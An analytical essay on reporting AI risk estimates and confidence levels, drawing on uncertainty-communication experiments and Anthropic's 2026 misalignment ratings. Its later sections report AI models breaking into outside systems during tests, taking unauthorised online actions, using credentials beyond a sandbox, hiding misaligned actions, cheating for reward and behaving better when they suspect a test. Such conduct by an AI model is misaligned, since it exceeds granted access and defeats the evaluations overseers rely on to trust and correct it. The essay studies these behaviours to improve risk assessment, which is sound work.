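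| Whether the mock office resembles real ones | Partly | Yes | Find out, justify relying on an expert, or don't decide |

The second question improves on a confidence rating alone. "Low confidence" makes every gap look like a reason to worry, even gaps that couldn't change the decision. The list assigns a definite consequence to each gap that could change the decision and none to the others. It does this through the decision rule, so nobody has to raise A's failure rate because the mock office may be unrealistic.

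The list can include only gaps that the decision-maker has noticed. Barrett and colleagues suggest checking every claim and assumption in the safety argument against a fixed set of prompts, as engineers do when they search a chemical plant for hazards. They also suggest that decision-makers should treat unease as a reason to look harder. Both methods could reveal gaps that would otherwise be missed, but neither helps much in finding a danger that the argument leaves out entirely.

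The second question is also easy to abuse, because a manager who wants to release A can write "no" beside every gap. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose testing the decision-maker, for example by showing them a plausible AI-written argument with a logical flaw and seeing whether they find it. A manager who missed the flaw would have trouble claiming to understand the safety argument. Nobody has taken these tests yet.

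## Do readers use a confidence rating when they are given one?

Suppose a risk report gives a 2% chance that an AI agent will leak customer data, with low confidence in that figure. A careful reader keeps 2% as the best estimate, remembers that the true figure could be quite different, and considers whether to wait for more tests. Another reader might ignore the confidence rating. A third might merge it with the score and conclude that the chance is 10%. If most readers merge the two anyway, reporting them separately loses much of its advantage over raising the score to account for ignorance.

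In experiments, people usually notice a warning that the evidence is weak, but they tend to merge it with the estimate. They do better when they are told why confidence is low and whether more work would help.

### What the words mean to readers and authors

Readers often misunderstand likelihood words even without a confidence rating. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested sentences from IPCC reports on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. One sentence called it "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would become more frequent, which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 90%. Most people took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham Now, a university news site. When the researchers printed percentages beside the words, more people understood them as the IPCC intended, and for the most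 extreme words the share who did so doubled.

Budescu (2016) also suggested that IPCC authors print a narrower range when their evidence allows it, such as "likely (65%–75%)". Readers could then learn something about the evidence from the width of the range, without a second scale.

The scientists who write the reports interpret the terms differently too. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 346 IPCC authors online in 2018, though many skipped questions. Respondents gave the lowest and highest probability they thought "likely" and "very unlikely" stood for, once with high confidence and once with medium confidence, both for the terms alone and for sentences from IPCC reports.

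Officially, "likely" means 66% to 100% whatever the confidence level. But the authors' answers were much less likely to fit the official range when the finding had only medium confidence:

| Term and official range | Answers within the range, high confidence | Answers within the range, medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (66–100%) | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely (0–10%) | 42% | 20% |

Medium confidence widened the authors' ranges by about 3 percentage points and pulled both ends towards 50%, so a "likely" event seemed less likely and a "very unlikely" one seemed more likely. If readers of AI risk reports react in the same way, a modest confidence rating will make a rare catastrophe sound more probable and a likely harm sound less probable, even though the assessor did not change the score.

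Many authors also gave a confidence level where the official guidance advises against one. When Kause and colleagues offered them the option of giving no level for a finding with little evidence and low agreement, only 12% chose it. Among physical scientists, 87% said they knew the guidance well or very well, compared with 64% of social scientists and engineers.

### Taking confidence for probability

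Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, looked for the same confusion among people who read intelligence reports. Their first experiment had 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and their second had 624, none of them analysts. Both groups consistently confused confidence with probability.

A lower confidence rating should mainly widen the range of values a reader considers possible. In these experiments, it moved the range more than it widened it. For example, someone might read "likely, with high confidence" as 65% to 75%. With low confidence, 50% to 90% would be a reasonable reading, but a reader who confuses confidence with likelihood might say 45% to 55%. That reader now thinks the event is less likely, but is as sure of their estimate as before.

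Moving the estimate can be reasonable, since Bayesian reasoning relies more on the prior when evidence is thin. But the estimate should move towards what similar cases suggest. Moving it towards 50% is hard to justify for a catastrophe that almost nobody thought had an even chance of happening. And if the assessor has already adjusted for the thin evidence, the reader is adjusting for it a second time.

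Something similar happens with medical evidence. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed Americans a graphic in which eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. In the first experiment, 949 people saw a label describing the evidence as high or low in quality or certainty. In the second, which had 1,191 participants, a third of them saw no label. Everyone saw the same percentages, and then rated the information and the eye protection from 1 to 7. These are the averages from the second experiment:

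| Label | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 |

The "low" label made eye protection seem less effective, so people confused the quality of the evidence with the size of the effect. The "high" label made no statistically significant difference compared with no label. In the first experiment, people who saw "low" were less willing to wear eye protection than those who saw "high", but the second found no clear difference.

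People who saw no label treated the evidence much as if it were strong, which is a good reason to include one. If an AI developer publishes a risk rating of "low" and says nothing about the evidence, readers will probably treat that evidence the same way.

The effect of a label may also depend on how the assessor words the claim. A "low quality" label weakened the claim that eye protection works. The same label might make readers more worried if it were attached to a claim that an AI system is safe, and reassure them if it were attached to a claim that the system is dangerous. Two companies with the same poor evidence could then leave their readers with opposite impressions of the risk.

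Clearer wording helps a little. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, gave people a summary of a trial of whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. They analysed answers from 543 people in the United States and 452 in Norway. Some read about the weakness of the evidence in the standard wording of GRADE, the medical grading system, some read about it in plain language, and some read nothing explicit about it. Here is how many correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was:

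| Wording | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Each of these percentages comes from fewer than 100 people, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Even with plain language, almost two thirds of the Americans and nearly half of the Norwegians got it wrong.

A long list of limitations can mislead people as well. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) reports on focus groups that saw a table of the sources of uncertainty in an assessment, with a plus or minus sign to show which way each one might have pushed the result. The least expert readers found the table confusing and thought the plus and minus signs cancelled out.

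### When confidence changes a decision

A reader who can't say exactly what "low confidence" means might still use it to make a sensible decision. *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023) tested this with reports about overseas military operations. In the first two experiments, 275 and 796 people read reports that gave a probability and a confidence level in words. Some versions added percentages, and in some of these the ranges changed with the confidence level. Participants estimated the probabilities themselves and said whether they would approve or delay each operation.

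The percentages helped people understand the likelihood words but not the confidence levels. Confidence had the wrong effect both on the width of the ranges people gave and on their decisions. Duke had expected the adjustable ranges to help, so this result counts against the idea that a well-designed scale will solve the problem. In a third experiment, with 510 people, telling them where the analyst's uncertainty came from made their willingness to approve an operation better match the confidence level.

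National security professionals did well with a report that explained the uncertainty in sentences. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, recruited 223 military officers and officials at the US National War College. One of their three scenarios was a raid to free five hostages, with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. Instead of a confidence level, the report contained three statements, which the researchers varied at random:

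- The analysts had little reliable evidence, or a large amount.
- They disagreed significantly about the probability, or hardly at all.
- They thought that further investigation could change their estimate substantially, or that it would not.

Respondents then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that leaders should approve the raid, and that leaders should gather more information first. A higher probability, less disagreement and an estimate less likely to change all increased support for acting. The effect of more reliable evidence on support narrowly missed statistical significance.

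The prospect of a changed estimate mattered most for the question about gathering more information, where its effect was twice as large as on any other answer. That is how a confidence rating ought to work. The average support for waiting, across all three scenarios, was:

| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts hardly disagree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

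When the analysts disagreed, respondents wanted to wait almost regardless of whether they would learn anything by waiting. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and it can be if the analysts might settle their differences by talking. Otherwise, the decision-maker will face the same disagreement next month, and the hostages may have been moved by then.

The experiment also didn't measure what probability respondents had in mind after reading the report, so we can't tell whether they treated probability and confidence separately. Someone who read "75%" and "little reliable evidence" may have lowered the 75% and supported the raid less for that reason. That adjustment doesn't explain the answers about waiting well, though, because the prospect of new information affected those answers far more than it affected support for the raid.

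In a second experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 people online to make political forecasts and rate their confidence in each forecast from 1 to 5 in the same three respects. People gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the ratings differed by at least three points a quarter of the time. People with no special training can therefore make distinctions that a single confidence level hides.

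Friedman and Zeckhauser also describe a president who used a confidence rating much as intended. In 2007, US intelligence analysts were almost certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but couldn't find the rest of the programme. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that he could report the programme only with low confidence. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor, because his policy required an imminent threat and low confidence made an attack hard to justify. The rating affected his decision without anyone having to claim that the site was probably harmless. Waiting also carried little risk, since the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon.

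Conversation can bring out the reasons behind an estimate, which a rating such as "medium confidence" leaves out. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, one CIA official put the chance that he was in the compound at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. President Barack Obama asked why they differed. Morell explained that the agency's mistakes about Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence, while the counterterrorism team had had a run of successes.

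### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

A company might leave out a low confidence rating because it fears that people will trust it less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a range, and others saw a sentence saying that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. Their average trust, from 1 to 7, was:

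| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four experiments, a range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no measurable effect on trust in the source. The sentence reduced both, but trust in the source only slightly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for ranges in a survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics. When BBC News added a range to the unemployment rate in a real article, the 1,531 readers who took part showed no significant loss of trust in the figure or the statisticians.

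Trusting an uncertain number less is reasonable. Losing trust in the people who admit the uncertainty would be a better reason not to report it, but that effect was small or absent. However, the numbers tested were official statistics with a known margin of error. AI developers often have no defensible range for a catastrophic risk, so they may have to describe the uncertainty in words, which reduced trust more. They also rate their own products, and readers may be less forgiving of a company than of government statisticians.

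Ranges can also fail to show readers how uncertain a number is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of some ranges and halved the width of others, but this made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Without context, a reader may see that a failure rate of 0.5% to 3% is uncertain but not that it is much more uncertain than 1.6% to 1.9%.

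### Deciding whether to release an AI system

None of these experiments asked anyone to decide about an AI system, so they are only indirect evidence about how people read AI risk reports. IPCC authors and intelligence analysts also merge the two ratings, so professional training probably won't prevent it. Professionals may still like having both. *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects for risk characterization* (Thekdi and Aven, 2025) found that risk analysts judged statements describing uncertainty and the strength of knowledge to be more appropriate than probabilities alone. This is evidence of what analysts prefer, but not of whether the added information improves their decisions.

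An executive deciding whether to release a model is better placed to use a confidence rating than most people in these studies. They can spend days on a report, question the people who wrote it and order more tests, as Obama did with the compound. A journalist or member of the public who sees only the headline rating is more like the people who looked at the graphic about eye protection. But the executive, unlike the participants, has money at stake, and one who wants to release the model may treat low confidence in a danger as permission to go ahead.

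Merging also matters more for rare disasters than for the probabilities in the military scenarios. If a reader's estimate moves 4 percentage points towards 50%, the expected harm hardly changes when the move is from 75% to 71%, but it is multiplied by five when the move is from 1% to 5%.

The experiments do suggest how to write the report. Agent B, which had no failures in ten runs, scored 1% under a prior based on the company's earlier agents. Instead of "1%, low confidence", its testers could write:

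*We estimate that B causes harm in 1% of its runs. This figure depends mostly on our earlier agents, because B has had only ten runs, and it already allows for that. Another 990 runs would take two days. If none of them failed, our estimate would fall to 0.02%, and if 20 failed, it would rise to 2%.*

The executive now knows where the uncertainty comes from and how far new evidence could move the estimate. Duke's participants were helped by the first kind of information, and Friedman and Zeckhauser's respondents used the second sensibly. With a release limit of 0.5%, two days of testing could change the decision. The testers have also said that the 1% includes an allowance for the small number of runs, so a reader has less reason to add another. A company could test whether this works by giving the two versions to different groups of managers and asking each group how often they expect B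 to fail and whether they would release it.

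## Why did Anthropic raise its misalignment rating when it became less certain?

Anthropic first rated the risk from misaligned models in October 2025. It kept the rating at "very low" until August 2026, while its models became much more capable:

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
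| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first of these ratings, for the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Four months later, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. In April, it reported that a model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, actively tried to hide such actions. Anthropic didn't think this made serious harm significantly more likely, so it kept the "very low" rating but said the risk was higher than before.

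In April, Anthropic had responded to direct evidence of bad behaviour by changing only the words after the grade. In August, it raised the grade itself, citing uncertainty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the summary of Anthropic's argument, which concluded that its claims pointed to a very low risk but rated the risk as low "in an abundance of caution" because Anthropic had become less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

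### How the arguments led to "very low"

Anthropic's August formula covers three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, so that it would show up across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, so that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the formula multiplies three factors, which Anthropic rated in words:

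| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with probability) | Low |

Every row has at least one small factor, so every product is small, and someone could easily get "very low" from this table.

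But the small factors aren't independent. Many of them depend on what Anthropic calls its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to oversee them. If a model can't hide what it does, a clean record is good evidence that it isn't badly misaligned, and staff will probably notice if it starts to misbehave. Both conclusions lose most of their support if the model can hide its behavior. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false.

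Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Take pervasive misalignment, and suppose that its probability is 1 in 1,000, that it would cause one catastrophe, and that safeguards would fail to prevent 30% of the harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × 1 × 0.3, or 0.0003 catastrophes. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that models can hide what they do, and that in this case the probability of misalignment is 5% and safeguards miss 90% of the harm. The expected harm becomes

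0.98 × 0.0003 + 0.02 × (0.05 × 1 × 0.9) = about 0.0012

This is four times as much, and three quarters of it comes from the 2% chance that the first claim is wrong. Ord and colleagues found the same effect for safety arguments that may be flawed.

On this reading, the two halves of Anthropic's sentence are consistent. The risk is very low if the claims are right, and low once the company allows for the chance that they are wrong. The higher rating is then the better estimate, and calling it "an abundance of caution" is misleading. But Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and Mowshowitz quotes this phrase and disagrees with it. If Anthropic meant that "very low" remains its best estimate after allowing for error, the higher rating includes a penalty for ignorance, and a reader calculating expected harm would want the "very low" rating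 instead.

### Mowshowitz's defence of the higher rating

Mowshowitz strongly agrees with the move to "low". He says that even if he accepted all of Anthropic's central claims, there would be enough doubt about the model of risk itself to justify the higher rating. He also disagrees that the arguments supported "very low", because the table above leaves out misalignment that somebody creates on purpose, for example by planting a hidden behaviour during training. Anthropic rates that risk separately, as "low". The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it is at least "low" even before allowing for ignorance.

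This objection is hard to answer if the words mean the same thing throughout the report, but they may not. Mowshowitz thinks "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so the overall conclusion rests partly on intuition. Without definitions, Anthropic could have used "low" loosely for the risk from deliberate misalignment and strictly for the total.

He also found that reading Anthropic's arguments made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger ones. This can sound perverse, since an argument for safety ought not to count against it. But if a strong argument would have reassured him, its absence has to worry him at least a little. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that a model is dangerous. They think that a developer with a safe model would fail to produce a strong argument 20% of the time, and that one with a dangerous model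 would fail 60% of the time. After seeing a weak argument, their belief should be

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

Weak evidence for safety can therefore raise a risk estimate without any penalty for ignorance, but the rise depends on the gap between the 20% and the 60%. If both figures were 80%, the belief would stay at 10%. The gap may be small, because the science of assessing misalignment is young and developers may lack strong arguments about safe models nearly as often as about dangerous ones.

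Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the risk "medium". He gives good reasons for rejecting "very low", but without defined grades we can't check whether those reasons justify a rating above "low".

### What the security incidents added

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins that it had found in its retrospective review of cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment gave them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the review missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering files for an outside review, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

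The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on August 4. Its staff had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

These incidents gave Anthropic evidence about its models and about its own ability to notice what they do. News coverage focused on the models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), for example, attributed the new rating to the incidents and didn't mention uncertainty. If the incidents had shown that Claude was worse than Anthropic thought, a higher rating would be an ordinary response to bad results and would have little to do with ignorance.

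Anthropic's account makes the second kind of evidence look more important. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, but it hadn't known that its models could break into other organisations' systems without anyone at Anthropic noticing. That is a good reason to trust its other clean records less, including the ones behind the misalignment rating.

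More searching should reduce this kind of ignorance, and Anthropic did search more. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic published the result on September 9 and still rated the risk "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. It had some reason to keep that rating, because a search for web addresses can find a break-in but can't find safety research that a model has quietly sabotaged.

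The rating also didn't rise when the risk did. In February, Anthropic still rated the risk "very low", although a model had broken into a real system in the January incident. Anthropic's record was as unreliable then as it was in August, but the company didn't know it. A rating that includes only the ignorance an assessor has noticed can therefore rise while the danger stays the same.

Anthropic handled a similar discovery about biological weapons differently. In 2026 it found that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build such weapons had not run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months. Mowshowitz puts the total at 133 million exchanges involving roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic raised its rating for this danger from "very low" to "low" and applied the change to its February rating as well. This was a correction, because the February rating was based partly on a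 safeguard that was not fully running at the time. Mowshowitz treats the correction as further evidence against "very low" for misalignment. The evidence is weak because it concerns a different danger, but it shows that Anthropic can be wrong about its own safeguards for nearly a year.

### The opposite choice for automated research

The August report also covers the risk that AI will take over so much research, especially research on AI itself, that progress becomes too fast to control. Anthropic reported less confidence about this risk but left the rating at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, attributes the lower confidence to the saturation of the company's best task-based tests, which means that models now score too close to the top for the tests to show how good they are.

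Anthropic also had to decide whether its models had crossed the early warning threshold in its policy, which is reached when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. It concluded that they hadn't, but wrote that "we are less confident" in this assessment, according to SiliconANGLE. One of its newer tests measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

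So the same document contains a clear example of folding in and a clear example of separate reporting. (The contrast may be less clean over a longer period. The security post has the research rating staying at "low", but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, described the February conclusion as "very low".)

Anthropic may raise a rating for uncertainty when the error is likely to be in one direction. That would explain the misalignment rating, because behaviour that nobody noticed is more likely to be bad than good, but it wouldn't explain why uncertainty didn't raise the research rating too. The error there is also in one direction, because a saturated test gives only a lower bound on ability. A model with a near-perfect score may be slightly or far better than the test can measure.

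Another possible principle is that hidden dangers need a bigger allowance than visible ones. If AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, its managers would probably see new models arriving sooner and could correct the rating within months. A model that successfully hid its aims would leave no such sign. This is a better reason to treat the two ratings differently, but it concerns how long a mistake would last more than how large the risk is today. It would justify a more cautious decision rule for misalignment at least as well as it would justify a higher score.

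The difference could also come from the coarseness of the scale. Suppose "very low" meant a risk below 1 in 1,000 and "low" meant anything from there to 1 in 100. Doubling a risk of 0.7 in 1,000 would raise its grade, but a risk of 3 in 1,000 would still be "low" after doubling. So Anthropic could have made the same allowance for ignorance in both cases and changed only one grade. Readers can't check this because the grades don't come with numbers.

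There is a simpler explanation for why Anthropic reported its confidence about the threshold separately. A model has either crossed the threshold or it hasn't, so a company that becomes slightly less sure can't raise its answer slightly. It can only say how confident it is. This doesn't explain why Anthropic also reported its confidence separately for the risk rating, which has several grades.

The way events unfolded explains both ratings better than any of these principles does. The incidents were sudden, public and embarrassing, while the tests of research ability became less useful gradually. A company can reasonably respond to a shock, but both ratings are "low", and a reader who compares them may not realise that one includes an allowance for ignorance, while ignorance about the other risk is described only in the accompanying text.

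The higher rating also had few visible consequences. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but was not broadly slowing development.

### METR's separate verdicts

METR has reviewed most of these reports, and it judges whether the rating is right separately from whether the developer has made a good case for it. It already did this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which agreed that the risk was low but explained that one disagreement with the argument had slightly reduced METR's confidence.

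The two verdicts differed most on automated research. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the wording was problematic. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating any of it.

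Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected its conclusion. But by May, METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low, although it found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

METR couldn't have conveyed both its view of the risk and its view of the evidence with a single grade. If it had raised the rating to "low" because it was dissatisfied with the survey, it would have misstated what it believed about Opus 4.6. If it had simply endorsed "very low", it would have approved an argument that might be used again for a more dangerous model. By judging the evidence separately, METR also told Anthropic what to fix. It recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options,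 along with other kinds of evidence that could give an earlier warning.

METR had an advantage over Anthropic, however, because people outside Anthropic had been using Opus 4.6 for months by the time METR wrote. A developer that has to rate a model before release can't wait for evidence from outside use, and if its argument is inadequate, it may have nothing better to base the rating on.

METR reviewed the August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered the rating that had gone up. They describe their October review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the result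 as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. METR had again accepted a rating while criticising the case for it, but this rating already included an allowance for uncertainty.

METR had much better access for its November review, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

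These two findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to come well before the danger. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic considers the most acute version of the threat to be AI research that feeds on itself until effective scale increases a thousandfold or even ten-billionfold in a single year. A doubled pace is only a possible early sign of that. Crossing the threshold still matters because Anthropic plans to complete several demanding security and oversight projects by the time its models reach it. If METR is right that they may have reached it in July, those projects may already be due, even though the risk rating is correct. A single score would not have shown this, whether or not Anthropic had raised the score.

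### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness gives assessors a more specific reason to think that their ignorance about misalignment is lopsided. METR raised this issue months before the rating changed. Its main disagreement with Anthropic in the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, was that evaluation awareness might be weakening the alignment assessment.

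Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. They give it a test that an aligned model always passes. How much a pass should reassure them depends on how often a misaligned model would pass too, and a misaligned model that recognises the test can pass by behaving well until it is over:

| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Chance that the model is misaligned after it passes |
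|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

If the testers ignore evaluation awareness, they may assume the first row is correct and report 0.6%. If they think the first and third rows are equally likely, they should report about 5%, more than eight times as much. Their doubt about the test almost has to raise the estimate, because a misaligned model has an obvious reason to look better during a test and little reason to look worse.

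This doubt can raise the estimate to 10% at most, because even if the test is worthless, the testers are only back where they started. So evaluation awareness can justify reversing the reduction a model got for passing tests, but it can't by itself justify a rating above what the assessor believed before testing. The estimate can go higher if the testers catch the model trying to deceive them, because that is new evidence about the model.

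Anthropic argues in the August report that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its alignment assessment. That claim is of limited use without an estimate of the effect's size. The test is partially useful whether a misaligned model would pass it 50% or 90% of the time, but the resulting risk estimates differ by nearly a factor of two. Mowshowitz adds that the effect should be much larger when the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters. An experiment with well-behaved models could therefore find hardly any effect and give false reassurance.

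One of Anthropic's experiments supports him. The company trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek reward, which led it to cheat on tasks when that raised its score. Anthropic then gave it coding problems described as a test for cheating. The model cheated significantly less, and often wrote in its reasoning that it was holding back because the test called for good behaviour. The same description made no significant difference to the version from before this training. So the test became less informative for the model with the problem and stayed the same for the model without it, which is the pattern in the table. Anthropic deliberately trained this model to cheat, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure its size in the models the company releases.

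The newest models recognise tests very often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this makes its real behaviour harder to predict. The 96% doesn't belong in the left-hand column of the table, though, because a model can suspect a test every time and still behave as it would anywhere else.

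In one of Anthropic's tests, models worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment that is supposed to keep them contained. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in only 3.1%. This could be a real improvement. It could also be the result of suspicion. If Mythos 5.2 were no better than Mythos 5 but behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, it would need to be suspicious in about 92% of scenarios to produce the same drop:

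1 − 3.1 / 39 = about 0.92

Given the UK finding, 92% doesn't seem far-fetched, although the institute used different tests. Some evidence supports the happier explanation. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, and voiced suspicion less often. If suspicion explained most of the drop, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse. But models don't always voice their suspicions, so suspicion could still explain most of the drop.

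Like evaluation awareness, the limitations Anthropic lists in the August report would all make the risk higher than stated. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognise tests more often, and context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find. An estimate that is a proper average should leave room for surprises in both directions, so this one-sided list suggests that Anthropic hasn't fully included its doubts in the estimate. It isn't proof, because limitations sections rarely list the ways in which a system might be safer than believed.

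A model's belief that it is in a test can also make it behave worse. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, without trying to hide what they were doing. A model that attacks a computer because it thinks the computer is part of an exercise might not attack one it knew was real, in which case the test would overstate the danger. Assessors therefore can't treat every sign of evaluation awareness as a reason to raise the rating. They need to know whether the model thinks it is being graded on good behaviour or on winning.

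## Which practice gives developers a reason to find out?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much to test their models, so they partly control how much an assessor knows. A developer that expects a low risk score for an untested model may prefer not to know what a test would find.

### What a test is worth to the company that pays for it

Suppose a new model fails in either 1% or 9% of its jobs, and the two rates are equally likely. A regulator lets makers release any model that scores below 6%, and the maker would earn $8 million from releasing this one. A test would reveal the true rate, and the maker would have to publish the result.

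The average of the two rates is 5%. If the regulator gives untested models that score, the maker can release the model without a test and earn its $8 million. If it tests the model, it has a 50% chance of finding a 9% rate and losing the release, so even a free test would cut its expected earnings to $4 million.

If the regulator scores untested models at their worst case, 9%, the maker earns nothing unless it tests, so it should be willing to pay up to $4 million for a test.

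Suppose instead that the regulator prints "low confidence" beside the 5%. The maker's position changes only if the decision rule uses the label:

| How the regulator treats an untested model | Profit without a test | Expected profit with a test, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scores it at 5% | $8 million | $4 million |
| Scores it at 9% | $0 | $4 million |
| Scores it at 5%, prints "low confidence" and ignores the label | $8 million | $4 million |
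| Scores it at 5%, prints "low confidence" and requires high confidence for release | $0 | $4 million |

Like a label, a higher score can fail to give developers a reason to investigate. Raising the 5% to 5.5% to account for ignorance would give the maker no reason to test, because both are below the limit. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" had few visible consequences, so it gave the company little direct reason to learn more.

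An average risk score that isn't raised for ignorance can also give developers enough reason to test. If the limit were 4%, a model scored at 5% would fail, and its developer would want the test. But a developer whose model scores just under the limit has less reason to test, because the model can already be released.

### When silence is bad news

So far the maker has had to publish its result. What if it can keep a bad one to itself?

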